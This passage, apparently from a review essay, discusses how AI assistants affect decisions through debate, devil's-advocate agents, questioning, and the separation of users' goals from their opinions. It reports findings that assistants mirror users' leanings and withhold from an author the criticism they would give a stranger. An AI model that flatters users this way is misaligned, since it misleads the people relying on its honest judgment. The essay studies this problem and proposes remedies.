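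The debate group started lower and so had more room to improve, and 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers asked about a related claim rather than the one debated, the gain was smaller and not significant. Still, in both experiments, hearing both sides helped, while hearing only one did not. Debate takes more time, because people must read two cases instead of one answer. It can also make a weak position seem more credible than it is.

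An AI devil's advocate argues against whatever view a group currently holds. The group therefore learns nothing from the position it takes, but may learn new facts from its arguments. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) reviews an experiment in which such an agent improved groups' risk predictions "under the right conditions". The paper also notes that people who play devil's advocate often argue weakly for points they don't believe, which is one reason to give the job to software.

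In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior group member said that the AI's dissent made them feel less alone in disagreeing. Another doubted the effort was worthwhile if the group would reach the same decision anyway. The paper hypothesizes that moderate challenge improves decisions, while too much exhausts people and puts them off using the system.

### Questions and absent people

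An assistant that only asks questions gives the user no conclusion to copy. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) describes such an assistant for students studying climate change. It asks them for evidence and raises the concerns of affected groups they have overlooked, but does not make the decision for them. This approach suits a classroom better than a clinic, because a doctor who can't identify a patch on an X-ray won't learn what it is by answering questions.

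Questions can accompany advice instead of replacing it. *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested AI-generated questions that prompted people to evaluate the AI's suggestions. The questions seemed to make the task feel simpler, but they could also lower trust by exposing the AI's limitations, which is a benefit if people had trusted it too much. By contrast, the clarifying questions about smart locks and travel plans made people check the answers less, perhaps because they were about what users wanted, not whether the advice was sound.

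In a quarrel, the other person usually has the missing evidence, so an obvious remedy is to have the assistant raise that person's point of view. The experiments on apologies don't show how well this would work on its own, because the chatbots that more often raised the other person's view also disapproved of the user.

The assistant also has only the user's account to go on. If a woman complains that her brother ignored her messages, it can suggest that he was ill or embarrassed, but it has no evidence of either. The suggestion may make her less certain, which is useful if she had been too sure. She has to ask her brother to get new information about what happened, so the assistant may help most by suggesting a good question to ask him.

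### Sharing goals without sharing conclusions

Removing all personal context would prevent much of the mirroring, but it would also make some advice useless. Suppose two people ask how to divide their money between a savings account and a stock fund, and both are leaning toward stocks. One needs the money next year for a house deposit, and the other is saving for retirement in thirty years. They should get different advice, which an assistant can give only if it has their goals. Their leanings alone wouldn't distinguish them, and without either goals or leanings, the assistant could offer only generalities.

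The experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann included a choice of this kind, but every opening message included the user's leaning, so it can't show how much of the assistant's one-sidedness came from that leaning. Leaving the leaning out would be an easy test, since users could still describe their circumstances.

Separating a person's goals and circumstances from their opinions could also improve how assistants use stored memories. Filtering memories by how closely they matched the question's wording blocked helpful ones along with harmful ones. A filter based on wording can't distinguish "needs the money next year" from "thinks stocks always win", but one that separated circumstances from opinions might keep the first and hold back the second.

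Users can do some of this themselves. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that models judged a person's conduct more critically when evaluating a written account of it than when replying to the account's author. Often they withheld the criticism from the author. Someone who wants a frank opinion could therefore present her story as a stranger's, though she would give up advice fitted to her situation and any comfort the assistant might have offered.

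The line between goals and conclusions is not always clear. A doctor who says "I want to know whether I can safely send this patient home" states a goal but also hints at the answer she would like. She could instead ask what care the patient needs, and add that the patient lives alone and prefers to avoid the hospital. The facts she chooses to mention may still favor one answer, and no change to the assistant can correct for a fact she left out.

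Sometimes a user wants the assistant to examine her conclusion, as when a doctor asks it to find the flaws in her treatment plan. She can first give it the facts and the patient's goals, save its recommendation, and only then show it her plan. Its critique may drift toward her plan, but she can compare it with the earlier recommendation.
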